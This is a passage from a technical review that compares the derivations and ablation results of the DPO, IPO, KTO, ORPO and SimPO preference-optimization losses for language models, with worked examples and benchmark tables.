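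The paper also predicts that DPO will do better when preference data contain little noise and few contradictions, and that KTO will do better when they contain enough of either. One could test this directly by reversing a known share of the labels in a clean dataset. DPO should lead at first, and KTO should overtake it as the share grows.

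## What do ORPO and SimPO keep of DPO's derivation, and what do they drop?

IPO and KTO change what DPO assumes about human preferences, but they still score an answer by how far its probability has moved from the reference policy. ORPO and SimPO have no reference policy and score an answer only by the probability the current model gives it, averaged over its tokens.

*ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) starts from a weakness of SFT, and *SimPO* (Meng and colleagues) starts from the way models generate text. Neither method began with a derivation like DPO's, though other researchers later supplied derivations for SimPO.

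### A penalty added to fine-tuning

SFT raises the probability of each token in a good example answer. Its loss has no term for bad answers, so it doesn't directly discourage them. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned the language model OPT-350M on only the chosen answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between assistant replies. The log-probabilities of the rejected answers also rose, and some rejected answers ended up more likely than the chosen ones.

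The ORPO paper concludes that SFT needs a mild penalty on the style of rejected answers. Earlier researchers had reduced repetition by penalizing a model for giving high probability to tokens it had just used. ORPO applies the same idea to whole answers. The model learns to avoid each prompt's rejected answer, so nobody has to compile a list of bad tokens.

Write $\bar p(y)$ for the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities. The odds and the loss are then

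$$\bar p(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}, \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{\bar p(y)}{1-\bar p(y)}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \bar p(y_w) \;-\; \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right)\right]$$

The first term of ORPO's loss is the SFT loss on the chosen answer. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, falls as the odds of the chosen answer grow relative to those of the rejected one. Hong and colleagues set $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models. They trained in one stage, directly from the pretrained model. Each batch takes half as many forward passes as in DPO, which has to evaluate both answers under two models.

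The pilot experiment is good evidence that SFT on chosen answers doesn't separate them from rejected ones. It is weaker evidence for merging SFT with preference training, because a preference stage after SFT could also separate the answers.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, question the merger on algebraic grounds. They rewrite the odds term, before weighting by $\lambda$, as

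$$-\log \bar p(y_w) \;-\; \log\big(1-\bar p(y_l)\big) \;+\; \log\Big[\bar p(y_w)\big(1-\bar p(y_l)\big) + \bar p(y_l)\big(1-\bar p(y_w)\big)\Big]$$

The first part is the SFT loss again, so they suggest that ORPO's separate SFT term may be redundant. But the last part partly offsets the first, so the odds term doesn't change if the odds of both answers halve. Only the separate SFT term stops both answers from becoming less likely together.

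### Odds or probabilities?

DPO and IPO use probability ratios. Hong and colleagues argue that a probability ratio would suppress rejected answers too strongly when preference training happens during SFT.

Suppose the chosen answer has an average token probability of 0.5, and training continues until the input to the log-sigmoid reaches 2. The rejected answer's average then has to fall to 0.12 with the odds ratio, 0.07 with the plain probability ratio, and about 0.00002 with the probability ratio scaled by a beta of 0.2. Such extreme suppression could harm a model that hasn't yet learned the domain.

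The ORPO paper supports its choice of the odds ratio over the probability ratio with a simulation, which draws 50,000 pairs of probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1 and compares the spread of the two log ratios. The standard deviations of the underlying distributions are about 2.57 for the log odds ratio, 1.41 for the log probability ratio, and 0.28 for the log probability ratio multiplied by a beta of 0.2. The odds ratio therefore reaches any given value with less contrast between the answers. But this is mostly a difference in scale. Multiplying the log probability ratio by about 1.8 would give it the same standard deviation as the log odds ratio, so the simulation isn't much of a reason to prefer odds to a larger beta.

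Rescaling can't remove the difference in shape between the log-odds and $\log \bar p$. A small change in $\log \bar p$ changes the log-odds by $1/(1-\bar p)$ times as much. This factor is 1.1 at an average probability of 0.1 and 10 at 0.9, so the odds term responds most strongly to answers that the model already finds likely. Hong and colleagues describe the factor as amplifying gradients when the likelihood is low, but it amplifies them more when the likelihood is high.

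ORPO's use of odds also depends on averaging log-probabilities over tokens. An answer of 20 tokens with a total log-probability of −20 has a probability of about two in a billion. Odds and probability are practically identical at that size, so without averaging, ORPO's odds ratio would be almost the same as a probability ratio. Averaging makes the two differ, but the odds then lose their usual meaning. Hong and colleagues explain odds of $k$ as the model being $k$ times more likely to produce the answer than not, which holds for the answer's actual probability but not for a per-token average.

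### SimPO's reward and its margin

Meng and colleagues keep DPO's pairwise loss but replace the reward. Theirs is $\beta \log \bar p(y)$, the average log-probability of an answer's tokens multiplied by beta:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \bar p(y_w) - \beta \log \bar p(y_l) - \gamma\big)\Big]$$

Here $\gamma$ is the target margin. SimPO's recommended ranges are 2.0 to 2.5 for beta and 0.5 to 1.5 for the margin. With beta at 2 and the margin at 0.5, the target is for the chosen answer's average log-probability per token to exceed the rejected one's by 0.25, which makes its average token about 28% more likely.

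The main argument for SimPO is that training should reward the quantity that guides generation, which is the answer's average log-likelihood under the model. A DPO model generates text without using the reference policy, so an answer can have a high implicit reward and still be unlikely under the model. In a DPO model trained for the SimPO paper, almost half of the training pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly had a lower average log-likelihood for the chosen answer than for the rejected one.

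This mismatch is real, but average log-likelihood is only loosely linked to generation. Beam search keeps several partial answers and often ranks them by this average. Ordinary sampling picks one token at a time, so how often it produces a given answer depends on the answer's total log-probability rather than the average.

The argument for averaging token log-probabilities instead of summing them is stronger. Suppose the chosen answer has 40 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.9, and the rejected one has 20 tokens with an average of −1.0. The chosen answer is more likely per token, but its total is −36, while the rejected answer's is −20. A reward based on totals would make the model raise the longer answer's probability enormously just to match the shorter one's. Averaging also spreads a longer answer's influence over its tokens. *RainbowPO (2024)*, a framework that combines features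 of several preference losses, describes this as discounting the gradient by the answer's length.

Meng and colleagues take the margin from classification, where training a model to separate two classes by a wider gap often helps it generalize. They note that this evidence comes from classifiers trained from random weights, whereas preference training starts from a capable model. In their experiments, quality rose with the margin up to a point and then fell. The classification argument gives a reason to try a margin but no way to choose its size, whereas IPO's target of $1/(2\tau)$ follows from its derivation.

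The margin also changes the preference model. Statisticians call such a term a home advantage, and *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (2025) treats the rejected answer as the home team. With a margin of 0.5, the formula gives each of two equally good answers a 38% chance of winning, so the probabilities add up to 76%. The margin also exaggerates the preferences in the data. If 80% of people prefer one answer, the best-fitting reward gap with the same margin is 1.73 instead of 1.39, which in the ordinary Bradley–Terry model would mean that 85% prefer it.

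SimPO's loss has no term that keeps the policy near its starting point. Meng and colleagues rely instead on a small learning rate, varied data, and the tendency of large models to retain what they know. They acknowledge that a model could in principle reach a low loss while its answers get worse.

### Where each loss leaves DPO's chain

DPO's derivation starts with an objective, solves it for the best policy, rearranges the solution to express the reward in terms of that policy, and puts the reward into the Bradley–Terry model.

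ORPO starts from the likelihood of good examples and adds a penalty, dropping DPO's initial objective of maximizing expected reward balanced against a KL penalty. It keeps only DPO's last step, which applies a log-sigmoid to a difference between scores. Gorbatovski and colleagues note that ORPO's odds score, unlike DPO's log-ratio, doesn't come directly from a reinforcement learning objective.

SimPO departs from DPO's derivation at the third step. Meng and colleagues replace DPO's expression for the reward with one that is not derived from the objective and its solution. They keep the fourth step but add the margin to it.

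Neither ORPO nor SimPO states an objective, although SimPO does state a preference model. Without an objective, we can't check whether the best policy solves it, but we can still find where a loss has its minimum. Suppose there are only two possible answers, each a single token, and 80% of people prefer the first. ORPO's SFT term alone is lowest when the model gives the first answer a probability of 80%, because that is how often it is the chosen one. The odds term alone is lowest at 67%. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the whole loss is lowest at about 78%, and a larger $\lambda$ moves that minimum closer to 67%.

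ORPO and SimPO both drop DPO's reference policy. ORPO's SFT term still gives the model some anchor by pulling it towards the chosen answers, but it doesn't tie the model to its starting point. SimPO's loss has no anchor. Both methods also use an average over an answer's tokens instead of the answer's true probability.

ORPO and SimPO give up a guarantee that DPO itself has only under global coverage, which is a demanding condition, so losing the guarantee matters less than it might appear to.

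### One pair under five losses

For example, a chosen answer might have 20 tokens and a rejected one 40. If the policy gives them log-probabilities of −20 and −36, and the reference policy gives them −22 and −37, the log-ratios are +2 and +1, while the policy's per-token averages are −1.0 and −0.9.

The table's last column gives each method's loss when two answers have equal scores or, for KTO, when their log-ratios are zero. A loss below that value means the method scores the preferred answer higher, except in KTO, which evaluates each answer separately.

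| Loss | Settings | Scores compared | Loss on this pair | Loss at equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | beta 0.1 | log-ratios +2 and +1 | 0.644 | 0.693 |
| IPO | $\tau$ 0.1 | gap of 1, target of 5 | 16 | 25 |
| KTO, chosen answer | beta 0.1, reference point 0, weight 1 | log-ratio +2 | 0.450 | 0.500 |
| KTO, rejected answer | the same | log-ratio +1 | 0.525 | 0.500 |
| ORPO, odds term only | none | log-odds −0.541 and −0.378 | 0.778 | 0.693 |
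| SimPO | beta 2, margin 0.5 | averages −1.0 and −0.9 | 1.103 | 0.974 |

Under DPO and IPO, the pair is correctly ordered, because training has raised the chosen answer's log-probability more than the rejected one's. IPO's loss is still large because the difference between the two increases is far from its target. Under KTO, the chosen answer is a success and the rejected one is a failure, because both have become more likely than under the reference policy. Under ORPO and SimPO, the pair is wrongly ordered, because the rejected answer has the higher average log-probability per token.

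The sizes of these losses can't be compared across methods. IPO's loss of 16 is about 25 times DPO's, but it falls to 0.25 for the same pair when $\tau$ is 1. The pair's gap of 1 is then above the target of 0.5, so training would narrow it.

The reversal between DPO and SimPO requires both of SimPO's changes. If we drop the reference policy but keep total log-probabilities, the chosen answer leads by 16. If we keep the reference policy but average each log-ratio over tokens, the chosen answer still leads, by 0.075. The rejected answer leads, by 0.1, only if we make both changes.

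Both verdicts are correct, because DPO measures how much training has changed the two answers' probabilities, while SimPO measures how likely their tokens are now. The pair has improved even by SimPO's measure, since the rejected answer led by 0.175 under the reference policy. To meet SimPO's margin by changing only the chosen answer's probability, training would have to raise its log-probability from −20 to −13, making the answer about 1,100 times as likely.

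On this pair, ORPO is mostly supervised fine-tuning, with a small correction from the odds term, which compares the chosen and rejected answers. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the SFT term contributes 1.0 of the full loss of 1.078. A small rise in the chosen answer's average log-probability also lowers the SFT term about 12 times as much as it lowers the weighted odds term.

### SimPO as DPO with a uniform reference

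In *AlphaDPO*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) supplied a derivation for SimPO by replacing DPO's reference policy with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. They claim that this reduces the reference terms to a constant, which they identify with SimPO's margin.

The constant doesn't work out as described. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a uniform model gives every token a log-probability of about −10.4. Two answers of equal length then have the same reference probability, so the supposed margin is zero. The answers in the worked pair differ in length by 20 tokens, so their reference terms differ by about 207. A uniform distribution over whole answers would make this difference zero for every pair.

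Wu and colleagues reply that chosen and rejected answers have different selection probabilities because a reward model scored them differently. But that difference comes from how the dataset was built, and a uniform distribution still gives the chosen answers no more probability than the rejected ones.

The result is exact, though, if we average DPO's log-ratios over tokens, because a uniform reference over the vocabulary then contributes the same amount to every answer and cancels. Length-normalized DPO with this reference is therefore SimPO with a margin of zero. This explains why SimPO has no reference policy, but the averaging and the margin are still additions to DPO.

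Wu and colleagues themselves say that the uniform assumption lacks a solid theoretical foundation. Under a uniform reference, random strings of tokens are as plausible as fluent sentences, whereas an SFT model strongly favours fluent ones.

### SimPO from maximum entropy

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, start from an objective with a different penalty. They maximize expected reward plus $\alpha$ times the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over possible answers:

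$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \alpha\, \mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The rest follows DPO's steps. The optimal policy is proportional to $e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}$, so the reward is $\alpha \log \pi(y \mid x)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry model and leaves a loss with no reference policy.

This is the uniform-reference argument in another form, because entropy over a finite set of answers is a constant minus the KL divergence from the uniform distribution. In the earlier three-answer toy case for DPO, the optimal probabilities change from 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34 (with $\beta$ at 1) to 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67 (with $\alpha$ at 1), because the reference policy's preference for the first answer no longer affects them.

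The loss that follows from this derivation uses total log-probabilities and has no margin. Çağatan and Akgün state that length normalization and the margin are later practical additions that do not follow from the derivation. The derived loss and SimPO can therefore differ on which answer the model favours. On the worked pair, the derived loss puts the chosen answer ahead by 16, while SimPO puts it behind.

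A small change to the objective brings the averaging inside. For their own reinforcement learning experiments, Çağatan and Akgün divide the entropy bonus for each answer by its length. They don't solve that objective on paper, but setting its derivative to zero gives

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\alpha}{|y|}\log \pi(y \mid x) + \frac{\alpha}{|y|} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt and cancels within a pair. The first term is SimPO's reward. The second differs between answers of different lengths, but not by much. With $\alpha$ at 2 it adds 0.05 to the comparison for lengths of 20 and 40 tokens, and 0.005 for lengths of 200 and 400. SimPO without its margin therefore comes very close to solving a stated objective under the Bradley–Terry model, given unlimited data that cover every answer. This is a better derivation than SimPO had when it appeared, though it still provides no reason to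 stay near the starting model.

Çağatan and Akgün interpret SimPO's margin, $\gamma$, as a fixed substitute for the reference policy, but they do not derive it. In the worked pair, the policy favours the chosen answer by 16 in total log-probability and the reference policy favours it by 15. DPO subtracts the second number from the first, so the reference policy acts as a margin that varies from pair to pair. Consistent with this interpretation, *RainbowPO* reports that adjusting an additional margin brought no improvement when the loss kept a reference policy and a well-chosen beta.

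There is little evidence that a fixed value is an adequate substitute for the reference policy's gap. Çağatan and Akgün plot this gap during DPO training on short summaries and find that it stays within a narrow range, but they plot batch averages, which hide the variation between pairs. Wu and colleagues plot the gap in their own training and find that it fluctuates randomly, which they take as a sign that the reference policy can't distinguish good answers from bad.

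### Derivations from a theory of choice

*DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Bradley–Terry model with a broader class of choice models in which people may decline to choose. The probabilities of the two choices can then add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability of abstaining. SimPO's margin can be interpreted this way, so in the earlier example of two equally good answers, the missing 24% would be people who don't choose. The interpretation would fit the data better if preference datasets recorded abstentions, but every standard pair has a labelled winner.

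They also derive length normalization by looking for the single probability that best represents all the token probabilities in an answer. If KL divergence measures the fit, the best choice is the geometric mean, as in SimPO. Using the Itakura–Saito divergence instead gives a correction that adds an amount proportional to length, as in the rival method R-DPO. The theory is consistent with both methods and gives no reason to prefer either.

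ORPO partly fits this framework too. Zhou and colleagues generalize the KL penalty to a wider family, one member of which produces log-odds where DPO has log-probabilities. Unlike ORPO, their general formula subtracts the reference policy's score. It also applies to the probabilities of whole answers, for which odds and probabilities hardly differ, and it doesn't produce ORPO's separate SFT term.

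Raheja and Pochhi make the broader claim that SimPO and ORPO are special cases of the objective that Azar and colleagues introduced for IPO, but their theorem covers only DPO, IPO and an earlier method called SLiC-HF. Their general formula takes log-ratios to a reference policy as input, so it can't yield SimPO's averages or ORPO's SFT term without changes.

*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) suggests a stricter standard for such claims. Its tool, Opal, either reduces two objectives to the same canonical form or produces a case that shows they differ. The paper concludes that much of the apparent variety among preference methods comes from rephrasing a small set of objectives. In the worked pair, DPO's score and SimPO's can't be rescaled versions of each other, because they order the same two answers differently.

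### What a derivation found afterwards can count for

A proof found after the experiments is just as valid as one found before them. If SimPO without a margin nearly solves an entropy objective, knowing this helps us see what the method assumes.

The later derivation of SimPO is weak evidence that the theory explains its results. Çağatan and Akgün cite SimPO's strong performance as their motivation, and few people would look for a derivation of a loss that had failed. Such a search can also succeed easily. Zhou and colleagues' main theorem is that any strictly increasing loss function is compatible with any choice model in their class. Bad losses can therefore qualify as easily as good ones, so compatibility tells us little about how well a loss performs.

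The theorem excludes functions that change direction, including IPO's squared loss. But IPO's original derivation is more complete than ORPO's or SimPO's. Since the framework admits SimPO and excludes IPO, whether a loss fits the framework is not a measure of how fully that loss follows from its own objective.

The theory also fits SimPO's results poorly. The original maximum-entropy derivation supports total log-probabilities, so removing length normalization brings SimPO closer to it. But when Meng and colleagues tested this, it hurt performance more than removing the margin did.

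A derivation found after the method can deserve more credit if it suggests something new to try. Wu and colleagues used the uniform-reference view to design AlphaDPO, which gives each pair its own margin, and report that it beats DPO and SimPO in their tests. This is modest support for the view, because they chose the form of the new margin heuristically, and someone could think of varying the margin without believing that SimPO has a uniform reference.

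Çağatan and Akgün ran a more demanding test. If the entropy objective explains why SimPO works, optimizing a version of it directly with reinforcement learning might work too. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using either a KL penalty or the length-normalized entropy bonus. At a learning rate that worked well with the KL penalty, the models trained with the entropy bonus over-optimized, exploiting flaws in the reward model instead of writing better summaries. A learning rate ten times lower stabilized the smallest model, but that model did about as well without the entropy bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model did not beat its SFT starting point with any entropy bonus they tried, even at the lower learning rates.

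Çağatan and Akgün ran each configuration only once, on a single task. Their test also adds a learned reward model that the policy can exploit. SimPO has no such model, so the failure doesn't contradict the proof about the objective's optimum. But it is evidence against the idea that entropy makes SimPO work. They attribute SimPO's stability to its fixed dataset and its target margin, neither of which comes from their derivation.

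## Did each method behave as its own derivation predicted?

A method can outperform others for reasons unrelated to its derivation. The best evidence on this comes from ablations, in which researchers remove or replace one component of a method and retrain the model. If the component that the derivation justifies produces the gain, removing or replacing it should eliminate most of the gain.

### Does IPO resist over-optimization?

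Azar and colleagues argued that DPO drifts far from the reference policy when labels look unanimous, and that IPO's fixed target prevents this. They tested the idea only on short lists of options. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested it on text in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). Rafailov also led the work on DPO, so the test didn't come from people with a stake in IPO.

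"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms" compared DPO, IPO and SLiC, an earlier method whose hinge loss is zero once the gap between two answers reaches a target. It used each method to train models from the open Pythia family, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, to summarize Reddit posts. It tried seven values of beta for each method and model size, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

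DPO, IPO and SLiC all over-optimized, meaning that their win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference policy grew. IPO was less prone to this and generally ended with a lower KL divergence at the same beta. Its win rate declined little or not at all with 6.9 billion parameters, but with 1 billion it declined almost immediately, as it did for DPO and SLiC.

This is the direction Azar and colleagues predicted, but part of the difference comes only from how each loss scales with beta. In this study's version of IPO's loss, the target for the gap is $1/\beta$. If 60% of people prefer one of two answers, IPO's loss is lowest at a gap of $0.2/\beta$ and DPO's at $0.41/\beta$. DPO's optimal gap is therefore about twice IPO's at the same beta, and doubling DPO's beta would remove much of the observed difference. A higher win rate at the same KL divergence would be better evidence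 for IPO than a lower KL divergence at the same beta.

The comparison with SLiC supports IPO's derivation more strongly. SLiC's loss also stops rewarding a wider gap at $1/\beta$, yet SLiC performed much like DPO, so a ceiling on the gap can't fully explain IPO's results. IPO differs from SLiC in two other ways. Its optimal gap shrinks as people become more divided, whereas SLiC's loss has its minimum at $1/\beta$ for any majority, however small. IPO's loss also rises again when the gap overshoots the target. Both properties come from the squared loss that Azar and colleagues derived, though the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

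Other results from the same study fit that explanation less well. DPO's beta clearly affected the final KL divergence, but the argument for IPO implies that beta loses its influence when labels look unanimous. That argument is about the minimum of the loss, and training for one pass through the data probably stops well short of that minimum.

Over-optimization also began surprisingly early. The runs with the weakest constraint did best after training on a quarter of the data, then got worse. The model had seen no pair more than once by then, so repeated training on the same few pairs can't have been pushing their gap towards infinity. Rafailov and colleagues blame the loss for being under-constrained, meaning that many different policies can satisfy it. IPO has this weakness too, because each pair constrains only the ratio between two probabilities.

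A later test gives IPO less support. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained Cohere's 7- and 35-billion-parameter Command R models using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, with six settings for each method. They scored answers to 433 prompts with a reward model and converted the scores into a probability of beating another model's answer. Results were worse when the gap in log-likelihood between chosen and rejected answers was very large, especially for DPO and IPO after 1,000 training steps. A run of 1,000 steps is about half of one pass through UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset with machine-made labels.

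IPO's theory doesn't imply that every setting is safe, since a small $\tau$ sets a large target for the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. But switching from DPO to IPO clearly isn't enough to avoid the problem. Users still have to choose $\tau$ well, much as they have to choose $\beta$ in DPO.

If IPO's restraint preserves what a model already knows, it should also preserve skills that preference training doesn't teach. Meng and colleagues trained models from four starting points with each method, then measured their accuracy on GSM8K, an arithmetic benchmark. For the two "Base" rows, they ran SFT on a pretrained model with UltraChat, a set of example conversations, and then used preference pairs from UltraFeedback. For the two "Instruct" rows, they started from released chat models and used pairs of answers those models had generated.

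| Starting point | Before preference training | DPO | IPO | KTO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 28.1 | 21.8 | 27.1 | 38.5 | 42.2 | 22.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 40.5 | 40.3 | 39.4 | 38.8 | 36.9 | 35.3 |
| Llama-3-Base | 46.3 | 38.7 | 22.7 | 39.0 | 50.0 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 68.7 | 49.8 | 58.2 | 57.0 | 64.6 | 50.7 |

Although IPO lost far more arithmetic ability than DPO on Llama-3-Base, it kept more on Mistral-Base and Llama-3-Instruct. So IPO's target does seem to limit movement away from the reference policy, as its derivation implies. There is much less evidence that this produces a better model than DPO with a well-chosen beta.

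### Can KTO do without pairs?

KTO's derivation implies that it can learn from separately labelled answers and cope with very unequal numbers of good and bad ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested this by randomly discarding desirable answers before training Llama-7B. With 90% of them gone, and the weight $\lambda_D$ raised to 13.33 to compensate, KTO still outperformed DPO. DPO was a fairly weak baseline here, because they also found that preference training added almost nothing to SFT in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

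Another test used Mistral-7B and OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations that volunteers wrote. Keeping only one answer for each prompt reduced the training data by 72%. The resulting KTO model had a win rate of 63.1% against the dataset's own answers, compared with 60.0% for DPO trained on all the pairs and 65.2% for KTO trained on all the answers. The 90% intervals extend nearly four points either way, so KTO's lead over DPO could be due to chance. But the test shows that KTO can work without pairs.

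In both tests, an answer counted as desirable because it had beaten another answer, not because someone had approved of it on its own. Users who click a thumbs-up button may apply a different standard, one that varies more from person to person. The tests therefore support KTO's claim about the data format better than its claim about the feedback companies would collect.

There is less evidence on the prediction that KTO will overtake DPO as labels get noisier. Ethayarajh and colleagues don't vary the share of wrong labels in their main experiments. They explain KTO's success by saying that public datasets are noisy and that even machine-made labels can be. Without a separate measurement of the noise, this explanation could fit either result, because a win for DPO could have been explained by saying the data were clean enough.

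### Which parts of KTO produce its gains?

The KTO paper's ablations are more informative. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained an SFT version of Mistral-7B for one pass on UltraFeedback, changing one part of the loss at a time. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K and on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Scores on general knowledge and programming varied much less.

| Training | GSM8K | BBH |
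|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO without the reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO without the reference policy, $\lambda_D$ = 1.75 | 47.5 | 51.6 |
| KTO with DPO's value function, $\log\sigma$ | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO with a straight line as value function | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO with undesirable answers weighted double | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| KTO with desirable answers weighted double | 43.0 | 45.3 |

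Every GSM8K score here is a multiple of half a point, which suggests that the evaluation used about 200 questions. If so, each score has a sampling error of around 3.5 points, so small differences between scores mean little.

KTO leads DPO by 13.5 points on GSM8K, but giving KTO the same value function as DPO removes 11 of those points. On BBH, the same change removes the whole lead. The modified method still scores answers separately and estimates a reference point, but it performs about as well as DPO, so most of KTO's advantage in this test comes from the shape of its value function.

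The logistic function and $\log\sigma$ differ most on answers that score badly for their label. These answers keep their influence under $\log\sigma$ but lose it under the logistic function. This fits the idea that KTO benefits from ignoring examples that are mislabelled or too hard to learn.

The ablation also partly supports prospect theory. Like the logistic function and unlike $\log\sigma$, Tversky and Kahneman's value function flattens for losses as well as gains. But it flattens far less than the logistic function, so the ablation supports the general S-shape without showing that the curve from the gambling experiments would work.

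Loss aversion, the best-known part of prospect theory, did not help KTO. When KTO gave undesirable answers twice the weight of desirable ones, close to the median ratio in prospect theory's experiments on people, its BBH score fell by 22 points and its GSM8K score by 6.5. The opposite weighting also hurt, and equal weights did best on both benchmarks. Benchmarks that reward correct answers may be poorly suited to detecting the benefits of caution, but these results do not support using the human ratio.

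The estimated reference point contributed less. Removing it lowered the score by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on BBH. KTO's theory implies that the estimate matters when the SFT data and the preference data differ, as they did here, so the drops are in the direction it predicts. However, the drop on GSM8K is close to the likely sampling error.

KTO should also underfit when beta is high, because the logistic function then flattens sooner and more examples lose their influence. As predicted, GSM8K accuracy fell from 54.0% with beta at 0.01 to 53.5% at 0.1 and 45.0% at 0.5. On BBH, however, the highest beta scored two points above the lowest.

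KTO's lead in arithmetic carries over to some set-ups but not others. Meng and colleagues followed nearly the same recipe in their Mistral-Base runs, where KTO led DPO by almost 17 points. KTO also led by 7.2 points on Llama-3-Instruct, but it was level with DPO on Llama-3-Base and trailed by 1.5 points on Mistral-Instruct. The loss had the same shape each time, so the size of its benefit must depend heavily on the model and the data.

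### Wider tests of prospect theory

The KTO paper also makes a claim about the class of "human-aware" losses, which includes DPO and KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared DPO and an offline version of PPO with two methods outside the class, SLiC and conditional SFT. Conditional SFT trains a model on answers tagged as good or bad, then prompts it with the "good" tag when generating. Across seven models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, the human-aware losses did at least as well as the others, but the gap was statistically significant only for models with at least 13 billion parameters.

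With two methods on each side, many other differences could explain the result. The more revealing finding was that offline PPO matched DPO on every model except the largest, although its reward was only +1 for chosen answers and −1 for rejected ones. This surprising result suggested that good-or-bad labels could be enough, and it helped motivate KTO's design, along with a theory of human judgement.

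KTO left out the part of prospect theory that covers people's distorted perception of probability. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), two of whom worked on KTO, build this distortion into several losses, including DPO and KTO, in *Humanline*. They argue that it helps explain why training on a model's own fresh answers usually beats training on a fixed dataset. In their experiments, the modified losses could match fresh-answer training using fixed data, and ran up to six times faster.

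This is better evidence for prospect theory than explaining old results would be, because the theory led to a change that worked. But the KTO paper had deliberately left this part out, so the later success supports prospect theory as a source of ideas more than it supports the particular choices in KTO's derivation.

### Does ORPO benefit from a single stage?

ORPO rests on two claims that can be tested separately. The first is that SFT needs a penalty on rejected answers, and the second is that this penalty belongs inside SFT rather than in a later stage. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested both on Llama 3.1 8B. They used UltraFeedback for both SFT and preference training, so a separate SFT stage gave the model no additional data.

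| Starting point | Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | SFT only | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| Pretrained model | ORPO, both terms | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| SFT model | ORPO, both terms | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| SFT model | ORPO, odds term only | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| SFT model | DPO | 23.4 | 17.5 |

Hong and colleagues observed that SFT also makes rejected answers more likely, so one would expect ORPO's penalty to help. Adding it to SFT more than doubled the win rate on both benchmarks.

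Combining SFT and preference training in a single stage does not help ORPO. Running SFT first and then training on the odds-ratio term alone raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1%, with standard errors of around 0.8 points. This made ORPO about level with DPO, and their intervals on Arena-Hard overlap.

The most informative run started from an SFT model but kept both terms in the loss. Its win rate was still only 13.4%, so the main problem is keeping the SFT term in the loss while the model learns from comparisons, rather than the lack of a separate SFT stage.

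A likely reason is that the SFT term outweighs the odds term. The best weight for the odds term in the one-stage runs was 1, the largest value tested and at least four times what Hong and colleagues used for their larger models. An even larger weight might have done better. The one-stage runs also used much higher learning rates than the runs from an SFT model. But they had their own range of rates and up to two passes through the data, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain a nine-point gap.

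Meng and colleagues report results in the same direction. They started ORPO from an SFT model in their comparisons because this worked better than starting from a pretrained one. Adding an SFT term to SimPO lowered its length-controlled win rate from 53.7% to 41.4%.

The SFT term does have a benefit that these win rates don't measure. Adding it to SimPO raised GSM8K accuracy from 55.7% to 64.1%. ORPO also left models better at arithmetic than DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO did from three of Meng and colleagues' four starting points, although it still made arithmetic worse in both Instruct set-ups. The term seems to preserve existing skills but lower judged answer quality. The arithmetic results give some support to Hong and colleagues' worry that suppressing rejected answers too strongly would damage a model.

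Avoiding a separate stage also saves a limited amount of training, because that stage can use much less data. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that the methods they tested reached at least 95% of their full score with about 10% of UltraChat, or roughly 21,000 examples.

ORPO also lacks a beta inside the log-sigmoid. Gorbatovski and colleagues added one to the odds term, kept the learning rate that worked best without it, and gained 3.46 points on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama 3.1 8B. The gain on Reddit summaries was 7.0 points with a 3-billion-parameter model. Hong and colleagues had defended the odds ratio partly because its natural spread suited training alongside SFT, but that scale isn't the best one, at least in a two-stage pipeline.

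ORPO is motivated by a real weakness in SFT, but its distinctive design choice lowers its win rate. Most of the gain comes from contrasting two answers, which DPO also does.

### Do SimPO's average and margin produce its gains?

Meng and colleagues removed SimPO's length normalization and its margin one at a time, and later added each to DPO. The last two columns give length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

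| Method | Reference policy | Length normalization | Margin | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | yes | no | no | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| DPO with margin | yes | no | yes | 15.2 | 23.0 |
| DPO with length normalization | yes | yes | no | 21.0 | 21.7 |
| SimPO without length normalization | no | no | yes | 11.9 | 19.1 |
| SimPO without margin | no | yes | no | 16.8 | 30.9 |
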